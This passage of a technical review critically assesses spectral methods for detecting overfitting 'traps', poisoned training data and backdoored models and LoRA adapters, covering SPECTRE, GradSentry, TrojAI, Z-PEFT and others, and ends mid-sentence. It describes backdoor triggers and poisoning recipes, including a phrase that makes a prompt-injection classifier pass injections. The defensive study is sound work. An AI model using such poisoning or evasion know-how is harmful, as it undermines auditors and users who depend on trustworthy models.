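With weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, the digit network lost only a little accuracy after its peak, and its first layer had 2 traps instead of 7.5. This fits the idea that traps increase with overfitting. However, the second layer had one trap with or without weight decay, even though the network lost much more accuracy without it. Traps may partly be a sign of very long training, which gives a few weights time to grow. The best check would be a network that trained just as long without losing any accuracy. The network with weight decay comes closest, and it has traps.

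The other control was meant to rule out that traps merely reflect the overall size of the weights. The phases came at different times in this experiment, so Prakash and Martin seem to have retrained the network from a different starting scale. That is a more useful check than multiplying every weight in a finished matrix by the same number, which could not change the count because the outliers and the edge would move by the same factor. Again they found no traps until accuracy fell, this time from an average of 89% to 62%.

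The weights had also grown by then, from an average overall norm of 16.8 around the peak to 27.6 after the fall, so this experiment does not separate the two explanations very well. The output layer's count, apparently 5.5 traps on average, is also doubtful, because a layer with ten outputs has only ten non-zero eigenvalues and the Marchenko-Pastur law describes large matrices.

### What a shuffle can detect

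Shuffling a matrix keeps its entries but discards their positions, so the trap count depends only on the distribution of the entries, apart from small random variation between shuffles. Scrambling a good network's weight matrices would break the network but leave its trap counts about the same. The name "correlation trap" is misleading because the shuffle removes the correlations between entries.

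An outlier can survive the shuffle if the entries have a non-zero mean or if a few of them are far larger than the rest. Both act like the planted signal in the spiked covariance model. Suppose an $N$ by $M$ matrix consists of noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ plus a signal with a single non-zero singular value $\theta$. The signal adds $\theta^2/N$ to the variance in one direction, so in units of $\sigma^2$ the population eigenvalue is

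$$\ell = 1 + \frac{\theta^2}{N\sigma^2}$$

An outlier appears when $\ell$ is greater than $1 + \sqrt{M/N}$, which rearranges to

$$\theta > \sigma\,(NM)^{1/4}$$

If the entries have mean $m$, the signal is a matrix with $m$ in every position, and its singular value is $|m|\sqrt{NM}$. The condition becomes

$$\frac{|m|}{\sigma} > \frac{1}{(NM)^{1/4}}$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the right-hand side is 1/31.6, so a mean of about 3% of the standard deviation is enough to produce an outlier. With a mean of 0.1 and a $\sigma$ of 1, the outlier is at 12.1, beyond the edge at 4. A mean this small would be hard to see in a histogram of the weights. The test gets more sensitive as matrices grow, and in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix a mean of 1.6% of the standard deviation is enough.

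For a single large entry, $\theta$ is the size of that entry. To produce a trap in the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the entry has to be about 32 standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens with normally distributed weights. In their earlier paper, Prakash and Martin correctly prove that one entry is enough if it is larger than $\sigma(\sqrt{N}+\sqrt{M})$, or about 63 standard deviations here. But they call this the exact threshold, which confuses the threshold with the edge of the bulk. Entries half as large can also produce a trap, as can several moderately large entries in the same row or column.

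Large entries are the likely cause in the digit network. After accuracy fell, the extreme weights in its first layer included -14.78 and 5.67. That layer's weights had started with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the typical weight hadn't grown much since then, these two were about 90 and 34 standard deviations from zero, above the threshold of 20 for a matrix of this shape. The reported size of one trap is harder to believe. Prakash and Martin give an eigenvalue of about $10^{6.5}$ for the second layer, a 200 by 200 matrix. If no entry was larger than the 4.68 they list for that layer, its eigenvalues could sum to at most about 4,400.

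Martin and Hinrichs note that the mean can drift from zero harmlessly, since nothing in training controls it directly, and they suggest that subtracting it may help. WeightWatcher apparently does not subtract it. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) describes the shuffle as flattening the matrix, permuting the entries and reshaping it, which preserves the mean, and mentions no centring step. An analyst can separate the two causes by subtracting the mean and counting the traps again, because this removes the traps that came from the mean and leaves those that came from large entries.

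Looking for very large weights directly would be simpler still. Prakash and Martin reject this because any cutoff would be arbitrary and depend on the scale of the weights and the architecture. But the cutoff $\sigma(NM)^{1/4}$ adjusts to both. They also object that a list of large weights can't distinguish general growth from one harmful structure. That is true, but the shuffled matrix can't either, because it contains the same weights in random positions.

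Prakash and Martin's theoretical argument that traps are harmful uses self-averaging, a concept from physics. A quantity self-averages if any large sample gives nearly the same value as any other. The average of a random sample of weights does not self-average if it depends heavily on whether the sample includes a few extreme weights. They infer that a layer with such weights will also do badly on new data. This inference is weak, because accuracy on new data depends on which examples the network is given, and the network uses all its weights on every example. The evidence that traps are harmful therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

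### The random-input test

Some traps do no damage, so Prakash and Martin propose a further test to find the ones that do. The tester maps a trap back to the original matrix, where the large entries are in their proper places, and replaces that direction with a random vector. The test needs no real data, because the tester runs the original and altered networks on random tokens for the transformers and Gaussian noise for the digit reader. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are identical.

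Within each of the three networks, removing higher-scoring traps changed test accuracy more, so the test seems to measure a trap's influence fairly well. Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if removing it changes test accuracy in either direction, which is broader than the usual sense of harm. Removing a trap usually lowered test accuracy, sometimes along with training accuracy, or made little difference. A high-scoring trap can therefore be something the network still depends on, and deleting every high-scoring trap could easily damage the model. The size of the scores also depends on the model, so they can be used to rank traps within one network but not to determine which of two networks is in worse shape.

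The digit network is the most convincing example of real damage. After its accuracy had fallen, Prakash and Martin scrambled the pixels of the test images, and the network assigned most of them to a few digits, especially 5. It almost always classified pure noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the images as a 5. The network apparently relied more on the overall strength of the input than on the shape of the digit. Replacing one first-layer trap with a random vector greatly weakened the bias towards 5. When they removed such a trap and continued training, the trap usually came back. These results link a trap to a specific fault, but only in one small network, and the researchers could recognise the fault because they had labelled images to check.

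### The scan of GPT-OSS

Prakash and Martin also counted traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. They found many, and suggest that models of this size may be overfitting their training data in harmful ways.

The count shows that some of the shuffled matrices have a spectrum unlike pure noise, probably because of a small non-zero mean or some very large weights. Either could be a normal result of training a large language model. In the small networks, Prakash and Martin measured test accuracy throughout training and saw the traps appear as it fell, but they have no such measurements for GPT-OSS. The scan can't show that either model has overfitted without a measured drop in accuracy on new data, or trap counts from comparable models known to be sound.

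The alphas of the two models don't settle the question either. In their earlier paper, Prakash and Martin reported that unusually many layers had an alpha below 2, which they consider a sign of overfitting. But traps can lower alpha by distorting the power-law fit, so a low alpha in a layer with traps is not independent evidence of overfitting. Martin now describes the warning thresholds for alpha in these models as heuristic.

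Subtracting each matrix's mean and recounting the traps would show how many come from large weights. The random-input test could then identify which traps affect the models' output. Only someone with snapshots from earlier in training could measure whether the models now do worse on new text than they did then.

Prakash and Martin describe the scan as screening evidence and warn against using trap counts as a general score for quality or safety. They also suggest that regulators could use traps as an unbiased gauge of a model's safety, but the evidence supports their warning better than this suggestion.

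## Finding poisoned training examples from activation covariance

An auditor who has both a model's weights and its training data can search for the poisoned examples directly. If the network has learned to respond to a feature these examples share, such as a trigger, their activations form a separate group, which adds variance in one direction.

### How a planted group adds variance

Suppose poisoned examples make up a share $e$ of a dataset, and their average activation differs from the clean average by a vector $d$, the shift. The overall average lies between the two, $e|d|$ away from the clean average and $(1-e)|d|$ away from the poisoned one. Weighting each group's offset by its share gives the covariance that comes from the gap between them:

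$$(1-e)\,e^2\,dd^\top + e\,(1-e)^2\,dd^\top = e(1-e)\,dd^\top$$

The rest of the covariance is the weighted average of the covariances within the two groups. The gap therefore adds a variance of $e(1-e)|d|^2$ along $d$ and none in directions perpendicular to it.

When $e$ is 5%, $e(1-e)$ is 0.0475. If the ordinary variance is at most 1 in every direction, the added variance exceeds it once $|d|^2$ is above 21, a shift of about 4.6 standard deviations. The data then vary more along $d$ than in any direction at right angles to it, so the top eigenvector of the covariance leans towards $d$. If clean activations varied equally in all directions, a smaller shift would be enough, because any added variance would make $d$ the direction of greatest variance. Sampling noise would still hide a 5% group among 5,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates each if its shift were below about 4.4, the threshold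 given by the theory of spiked covariance matrices.

The auditor also has to tell individual examples apart. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) call the clean and poisoned groups spectrally separable if, along the top eigenvector, fewer than a share $e$ of the clean examples lie farther than some cutoff from the overall average and fewer than a share $e$ of the poisoned examples lie closer. They prove that the groups are separable if $|d|^2$ is at least $6\sigma^2/e$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction.

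| Poisoned share | Shift at which the added variance reaches 1 | Shift at which the proof guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.7 |

The guarantee is strict because the proof has to hold for groups of any shape. For two normally distributed groups with a variance of 1 in every direction, a shift of 4.6 is enough to meet the definition at 5%. A cutoff of 2.1 would then miss about 1% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 4% of the clean ones. Because clean examples are far more numerous, an auditor checking 5,000 examples would flag about 190 clean ones along with about 247 poisoned ones.

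### The 2018 method

Tran and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for image classifiers:

1. Train the network on the suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples assigned to one class and record their activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the class average and find the top singular vector $v$ of the resulting matrix.
4. Score each example by $\big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$, where $h_i$ is its activation vector and $\bar h$ is the class average.
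5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned.
6. Do the same for every other class, then retrain the network from scratch on what is left.

Grouping by class makes the search much easier. In a backdoor attack on a classifier, the poisoned examples usually all have the label the attacker wants the trigger to produce. If an attacker adds 250 images to one class of 5,000, they make up 4.8% of that class but only 0.5% of a dataset with ten such classes. Without grouping, the shift needed to add a variance of 1 would rise from about 4.7 to about 14, and the ordinary differences between classes would also add a lot of variance.

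The method uses activations because the trigger strongly predicts the label, so training should amplify the trigger's signal. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Images from one class were marked with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added to another class under the wrong label. In one run with 250 such images labelled "horse", the trained network misread 99.8% of test images that had the trigger. The filter removed every poisoned image, and the retrained network misread 1.0%, against 0.8% for a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst run, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the "bird" class, but the retrained network misread only 2.0%. Before filtering, the backdoor in that run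 had worked 74.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any run, which makes sense if a poorly learned trigger shifts the activations less.

These were good results for 2018, but the triggers were simple and the networks small. The method is also label-free only in a limited sense. The auditor doesn't need known examples of poison or hand-checked labels, but does need the dataset's class labels, both to train the network and to group the examples.

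The auditor also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and has no obvious way to know it. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, the algorithm removes 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in all. At least 7,000 of these are clean if the attacker poisoned one class with 500 images, and all of them are clean if there was no attack. Training often works well without them, but the auditor can't conclude from the removals that anyone tampered with the data.

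### Natural subgroups

The covariance formula holds for any group, including harmless ones. If 5% of the pictures labelled "dog" show chihuahuas, and their activations are far from those of other dog pictures, they will add variance just as poison does. Two of the four reviewers raised this problem in the published NIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). One of them remained unconvinced after the rebuttal, partly because nobody had tested whether harmless outliers would make the algorithm fail.

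Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The filter removed all the poisoned cars in all eight runs. But this tests only part of the problem, because cats and dogs each make up about half of the merged class, so both are about equally far from the class average and neither gets unusually high scores. An even split can still add enough variance to hide the poison's direction. For the same distance between the two groups' averages, it adds more than five times as much variance as a 5% group does. The test suggests that the poison was far enough from the cats and dogs for this not to matter. A small natural subgroup would be a harder case, because its members would get high scores themselves and the filter would remove them as poison.

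### Whitening the clean data

The 2018 method fails when the clean data have more variance in some other direction than the poisoned dataset has along $d$. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 25 in one direction and 1 in a second, and 5% of the examples are poisoned with a shift of 6 along the second. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to 2.7, but the top singular vector still points along the first direction, which is unrelated to the poison.

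Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happens often when there is little poison. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with a single-pixel trigger, 125 poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked 63% of the time. Filtering the data with the 2018 method and retraining raised this to 83%, because the filter had removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in.

Their remedy is to whiten the activations, rescaling them so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance of the noisy direction falls from 25 to 1, while that of the poisoned direction stays at 2.7 and is now the largest. But the auditor doesn't know which data are clean, and whitening with the covariance of all the data would shrink the poisoned direction's variance to 1 as well. The poison then no longer stands out in the spectrum, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated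 Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out, and the top direction is no more likely to be the poison's than any other.

SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, whose result changes only slightly when a small share of the examples are planted. Its guarantee assumes that the clean data are normally distributed and that there are at least about $d^2/e^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $e$ is the poisoned fraction. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images with 4,096 coordinates each, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to at most about 100 leading directions. Even 50 coordinates with 5% poison would require about a million examples, ignoring constants, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works here.

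SPECTRE's last step is a new score that gives more weight to directions with more variance after whitening. With its standard setting, the top direction counts about 55 times as much as one with a variance of 1. The score uses several directions because an attacker can split the poison into groups with different triggers, which spreads the signal. Scoring along only the top direction may then miss some of the poison, while counting all directions equally hides a faint signal in noise.

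The table shows how many poisoned images the method removed in its full form and with parts left out. Every version used the new score.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

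Robust whitening matters mainly when few training examples are poisoned. Hayase and colleagues also tested poisoned images that look correctly labelled, such as slightly altered images of deer labelled "deer", with a small pattern in the corners. With 62 such images in the class, the 2018 method found none and SPECTRE found all of them, for each of the three kinds of alteration they tried.

SPECTRE can also identify the class the attacker targeted by finding the class with the highest average score. But it still removes 1.5 times an assumed number of poisoned examples, and in these tests that number was correct. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies training sets condensed into a few synthetic images, SPECTRE worked on some datasets but failed on CIFAR-10.

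### Code models and the choice of settings

Many datasets of text and code have no classes, so the detector has to search the whole training set as one group. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. All the poisoned functions contained a trigger and shared one summary, which described the function as safe. The trigger was a fixed piece of code that never runs, a randomly generated piece of such code, or a set of changes adapted to each function.

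Earlier studies of code models usually scored examples along the top ten singular vectors and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues compared this with 28 combinations of settings, varying the number of singular vectors (1 to 50), the small code model used for activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The table shows how often the backdoor still worked after filtering and retraining. An attack counted as a failure if the detector flagged the test input.

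| Trigger | Poisoned share | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Random | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues call the usual settings suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, although the attack's success differs in only five. The "best" column is also optimistic, because it reports the best of 28 results, chosen after they were measured. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure them.

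The best number of singular vectors depended on the amount of poison. At 1%, the detector mostly stopped the backdoor with 15 or more vectors and mostly failed with fewer than ten. At 5%, it did better with about three. At 10%, two vectors gave the best average, but the backdoor still worked more than 70% of the time. The covariance formula suggests why. For the same shift, a 10% group adds nine times as much variance as a 1% group, so its direction is more likely to be among the top few, and including more directions then mostly adds ordinary variation to the scores. A 1% group's direction ranks lower, so a detector that uses only a few vectors misses it. The usual choice of ten vectors was enough at 1% but apparently too many at the higher rates.

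Removing more data also helped, which makes the success at 1% poisoning less impressive. A filter that removes 10% of a dataset with 1% poisoned examples can discard nine clean examples for every poisoned one.

The best settings therefore depend on a poison rate that the auditor doesn't know. Le and colleagues suggest estimating it from the model's test score. If the test data come from the same poisoned source, a model that has learned the attacker's summary will score suspiciously well on them. With the random trigger at 10% poison, the BLEU score rose from 17.5 to 25.6. At 1% it rose only to 18.0, too little to notice, so the estimate can detect heavy poisoning but can't rule out light poisoning.

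They also question how researchers compare settings. Many studies report recall, the share of the poison that the filter removes, but across all the experiments its rank correlation with the defence's success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Recall doesn't account for how much poison there was to begin with. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, removing 90% of the poison leaves 10 poisoned examples if the poisoning rate was 1%, and 100 if it was 10%. An auditor can't use the better measure, however, because calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

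Some of the detector's errors seem to occur because its scores partly reflect a function's length and complexity. With 10% poison and CodeT5's activations, the poisoned functions it caught averaged 120 tokens and those it missed averaged 41. With CodeBERT's activations, the ones it caught were shorter, averaging 91 tokens compared with 118 for those it missed.

### Poison without a trigger

Poison is harder to find when its examples have no trigger in common. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) studied models that write Python code from a description. The attack replaced some of the secure code with insecure code that did the same job, but kept the descriptions unchanged. Improta measured detection by the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and is 1 for a perfect detector.

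Spectral signatures did badly, with a best F1 score of 0.34. That score was for CodeT5+ with 20% poison, where half of the flagged examples were poisoned and three quarters of the poisoned examples went undetected. For CodeBERT, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with about 20% if examples had been flagged at random. The top directions evidently picked out some feature of the clean code.

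Part of the failure comes from fixing the number of examples to flag. Judging from Improta's figures, the detector flagged about a tenth of the data whatever the poison rate. At 20% poison, even a perfect ranking would therefore have missed about half of the poisoned examples. On the clean dataset, the detector wrongly flagged about a tenth of the examples. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, did better without using spectra, with an F1 score of 0.70 at 20% poison and 0.40 at 5%.

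*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar problem in language-model data. It mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of mathematics problems and tried several filters, including a language model that judged each example. In most settings the filters found none of the poison, and the best F1 score was 0.378. This shows that poison can closely resemble ordinary training data, and a covariance test works only if the model's activations still separate the two. None of the filters was spectral, so the result doesn't measure how well a covariance test would do.

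*From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes a spectral filter for the worked examples that a user puts in a language model's prompt. The filter uses activations from a separate, general-purpose text encoder. This avoids training a model on the suspect data, but because the encoder has never learned the poison, its activations are less likely to amplify it.

### Spectra of single examples

An auditor can compute a spectrum for each example separately instead of looking for a group. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the question-and-answer data used to fine-tune language models. It uses gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example would change the weights. The method doesn't need classes or an assumed poison rate.

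For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient for the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. It takes the 16 largest singular values of part of this gradient, calculates the entropy of their shares, and divides by the logarithm of 16. The resulting score measures effective rank on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means that the gradient uses about eight directions. Poisoned examples had higher scores than clean ones. GradSentry plots the scores of the whole dataset and puts the cutoff in the valley between the two peaks, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

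In tests on Llama-2-7B with four datasets and four kinds of trigger, GradSentry found all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. At a 10% rate, it flagged few clean examples in three of the datasets, but in the fourth, WebQA, a little under half of the flagged examples were clean. On datasets without poison, it kept 97% of the examples on average, and 89% of WebQA. The best cutoff ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 depending on the model, so the fallback value of 0.7 may flag more clean examples for some models.

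Poisoned examples may have high scores because their answers are longer. This is a simpler explanation than the one Zhao and colleagues give, which is that these examples have to teach the model both the normal task and the trigger. Every attack in these tests added the same text to the correct answer, inviting the user to click a link for more information. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to predict, and each term adds at most one direction. If training counts only the tokens of the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, the gradient for a two-token answer has at most two non-zero singular values and a score of at most 0.25. Adding a dozen tokens raises that limit, even if they are harmless.

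If length is the cause, GradSentry would flag clean long answers in a dataset of mostly short ones and miss an attack that replaced one short answer with another. Testing it on poisoned and clean answers of the same length would show whether length is the cause.

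## Classifying backdoored models by the spectra of their weights

A tester who has only a model's weights can't search its training data for poisoned examples. But with many similar models, each known to be clean or backdoored, the tester can train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Most detectors of this type work as follows:

1. Collect or train many models, some clean and some with a known backdoor.
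2. Take each model's weights, or subtract the weights of a trusted base model from them.
3. Reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as the largest singular values of each matrix and the entropy of its spectrum.
4. Train a classifier on the lists and their labels.
5. Compute the same list for a new model and raise an alarm if the classifier's score is above a threshold.

Users of the trained detector don't need to know the trigger or run the suspect model. Training it, however, requires labelled examples of backdoored models, and it may miss kinds of backdoor that those examples don't include. The same approach predicted test accuracy very well when researchers had 120,000 labelled networks, but collections of backdoored models are usually much smaller.

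### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested this approach on a large scale in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each round of the programme's contests, evaluators at the US standards agency NIST trained clean and backdoored models for one kind of task, gave the competing teams a labelled sample, and scored their detectors on models the teams had not seen.

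A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), including Michael Mahoney of the heavy-tail research, computed many statistics for each layer. Some were spectral, such as the top singular values, the spectral entropy and several norms. Others were simpler, such as the smallest, largest and average weight. The team fed them all to standard classifiers such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

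Because ICSI's team mixed both kinds of statistic, its results don't show how much the spectra contributed. SRI International's results suggest that spectra alone can lose useful information. Its team used histograms of weights and eigenvalues to find backdoors in small networks that detect malicious PDF files, and got an AUC of 0.67. On the same task, a network that took the raw weights as input got 0.80, and ICSI's mixture got 0.99.

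Reese and colleagues also describe a linear classifier that doesn't use spectra. It subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's, picks the 1,000 weights that best separate the labelled models, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, and adds the results. This works when all the models are fine-tuned from the same public model, because a weight in a given position plays much the same role in each.

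Networks trained from different random starting weights can use neurons in different positions for the same role. The linear classifier's AUC was only 0.54 on small digit-reading networks trained this way. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised it to 0.87. Singular values have a similar advantage because reordering the neurons doesn't change them. But when the models shared a starting point, sorting discarded useful information, lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of fine-tuned image classifiers.

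### Model size and the rival method

The main alternative to weight analysis in TrojAI was trigger inversion, which searches for a small change, such as a patch in an image or a phrase in a text, that makes the model switch to one particular answer on many inputs. The table compares AUCs, using the best trigger-inversion result for each round. A dash means the report gives no result.

| Task and round | ICSI's weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
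|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (10) | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification (11) | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection (13) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Simple game (14) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (15) | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Randomised game (16) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection (17) | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Malware detection (18) | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models (19) | – | – | 1.00 |

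In five of the seven rounds with results for both approaches, the better weight method matched or beat trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. They found weight analysis fast and cheap, and best suited to small models for which a labelled reference set exists. (They use the term trigger inversion loosely. In the two game rounds, the detector in the last column measured how the model's decisions responded to small changes in ordinary inputs, and did not search for a trigger.)

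The ICSI team held the dataset and the type of trigger fixed and found that detection got worse as the models got larger. Its explanation is that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small one has to change a few weights a lot. The team also cautions that a larger model produces more features, so a classifier trained on the same number of models overfits more easily, and that the larger models often had a different architecture. Detection may therefore have gotten worse because the backdoor left fainter traces, or just because the classifier had too few examples.

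Another advantage of trigger inversion is that a tester can check its result by trying the trigger it finds, whereas a weight classifier gives only a score. However, trigger inversion takes much more computation per model and tends to miss complex triggers. Its perfect score on language models also may not hold for less reliable backdoors. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors from that round on 12 language models with such backdoors, the AUC fell to roughly chance level in the worst case.

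One weight test from the programme can work without labelled models. A team from the University of California, San Diego, reasoned that if a trigger sends every input to one class, an unusually wide range of features must lead to that class. Its row in the final layer should then contain unusually large positive weights. The test sums each row and applies a standard statistical test for a single outlier. It covers only classifiers with that kind of trigger. Labelled models still help in setting the threshold, because the normal variation between rows depends on the architecture and data.

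### Twenty numbers per adapter

A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each weight matrix it modifies, and their product $BA$ is the change to that weight matrix. If the adapter's rank is 16, $BA$ has at most 16 non-zero singular values, even if it has thousands of rows and columns.

A tester can find these values without computing $BA$. Any thin matrix factors into one with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small square one, so write $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$. Then

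$$BA = Q_B\,(R_B R_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top$$

Multiplying by the $Q$ matrices changes directions but not lengths, so the 16-by-16 matrix in the middle has the same non-zero singular values as $BA$.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use this shortcut to compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, the 21st:

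- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of them all
- the entropy of the shares
- the kurtosis of the matrix's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

Kurtosis depends on individual entries, so it is not a spectral statistic. The other statistics measure size and concentration. Suppose a clean update has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and a backdoor doubles the first. The largest value's share of the total rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the entropy of the shares falls from 1.21 to 0.98. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect this pattern because a backdoor often links a simple trigger to a simple response, and that link may need only a few directions.

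Three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, each had a separate detector. Each detector was a logistic regression, which multiplies every feature by a learned weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The clean adapters covered eight datasets, including mathematics problems and programming tasks. The poisoned ones responded to the rare token "cf" or to the phrase "Important update:", and between 1% and 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. Each detector made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones.

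No single statistic explains this success. Averaged over the four matrices, the Frobenius norm had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. Kurtosis reached 0.98 for Llama but 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy did best. The detectors therefore rely on different combinations of features, and a tester with a new base model needs a new labelled collection.

The test was also easy in some ways. The new adapters had the same two triggers, the same rank and the same range of poisoning rates as those used for training. The researchers also seem to have fine-tuned only one layer in each adapter, whereas many public adapters change every layer, so the backdoor had to be in the matrices that the detector examined. The choice of layer also mattered. On a combined measure of how well the two groups separated, from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

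### Attacks missing from the training set

A tester can't know in advance which attack someone has used, so *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on attacks they hadn't been trained on. It used PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters that contains the updates to the attention query and value matrices.

The detector, Z-PEFT, computes a separate spectrum for each attention head. Each head in a layer uses its own block of rows in the weight matrix, so a backdoor that strongly changes one head might be hard to see in the spectrum of the whole matrix. For each head, Z-PEFT records the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including the effective rank. It does this for the query update, the value update and their sum.

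For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, that makes $32 \times 32 \times 3 \times 16 = 49{,}152$ features per adapter. One of the main experiments had only 850 training adapters, so a classifier could easily overfit. Pitzalis and colleagues limit this risk with logistic regression that penalizes large coefficients.

In that experiment, they trained on three of four attacks against a news-classification task and tested on the fourth. The table shows the AUC for each attack they left out.

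| Trigger in the unseen attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare words | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| A sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| A writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

PEFTGuard is an earlier detector that feeds the raw updates to a neural network. Its training had to stop after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data, so it might have done better with more time. Z-PEFT finished training in about half an hour.

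The five-feature detector is a reduced form of the one by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. It merges the attention matrices of layer 21 and computes only one set of statistics. Even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was only 0.41 to 0.64 for three of the four attacks, so unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain its failure. The full version keeps the matrices separate and might do better, though PADBench lacks two of the four matrices that version needs. Still, the result suggests that perfect accuracy on one collection of adapters may not carry over to another.

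Z-PEFT also performs poorly on some unfamiliar attacks and adapter types. Its AUC was only 0.64 on an unseen attack against instruction-following adapters. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives different matrices different ranks, the AUC on those adapters was 0.26. The detector usually ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.74, but a tester without labelled AdaLoRA adapters would have no reason to reverse them.

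### When the seed matters more than the poison

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) examined how detection changes with the size of the base model. The adapters in this study teach Qwen 2.5 to recognise prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack a language model. To install the backdoor, Lelle put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of some injections and labelled them harmless. Adding 25 of these to the 546 ordinary examples was enough to make the 1.5-billion-parameter model accept every injection that began with the phrase.

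Lelle's best statistic for this model is the spread of matrix norms. Each adapter changes 196 matrices. For each change, Lelle computes the Frobenius norm and divides it by the square root of the number of entries, so that large and small matrices are comparable. The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 values. It depends on the overall size of each change's singular values but not on the shape of the spectrum.

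This statistic had an AUC of 1.00 on 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, but the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Norms generally separated the two groups well. Most measures of concentration, meaning how far a few singular values dominate the spectrum, were close to chance, although the average entropy in the MLP layers (the blocks between the attention layers) reached an AUC of 0.92. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found instead that norms were weak indicators and measures of concentration were more informative. The two studies used different models, tasks and layers, so there may be no spectral signature common to all backdoors.

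At 7 billion parameters, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of examples to poison, now mattered more than the amount of poison. Measured in millionths, the numbers were:

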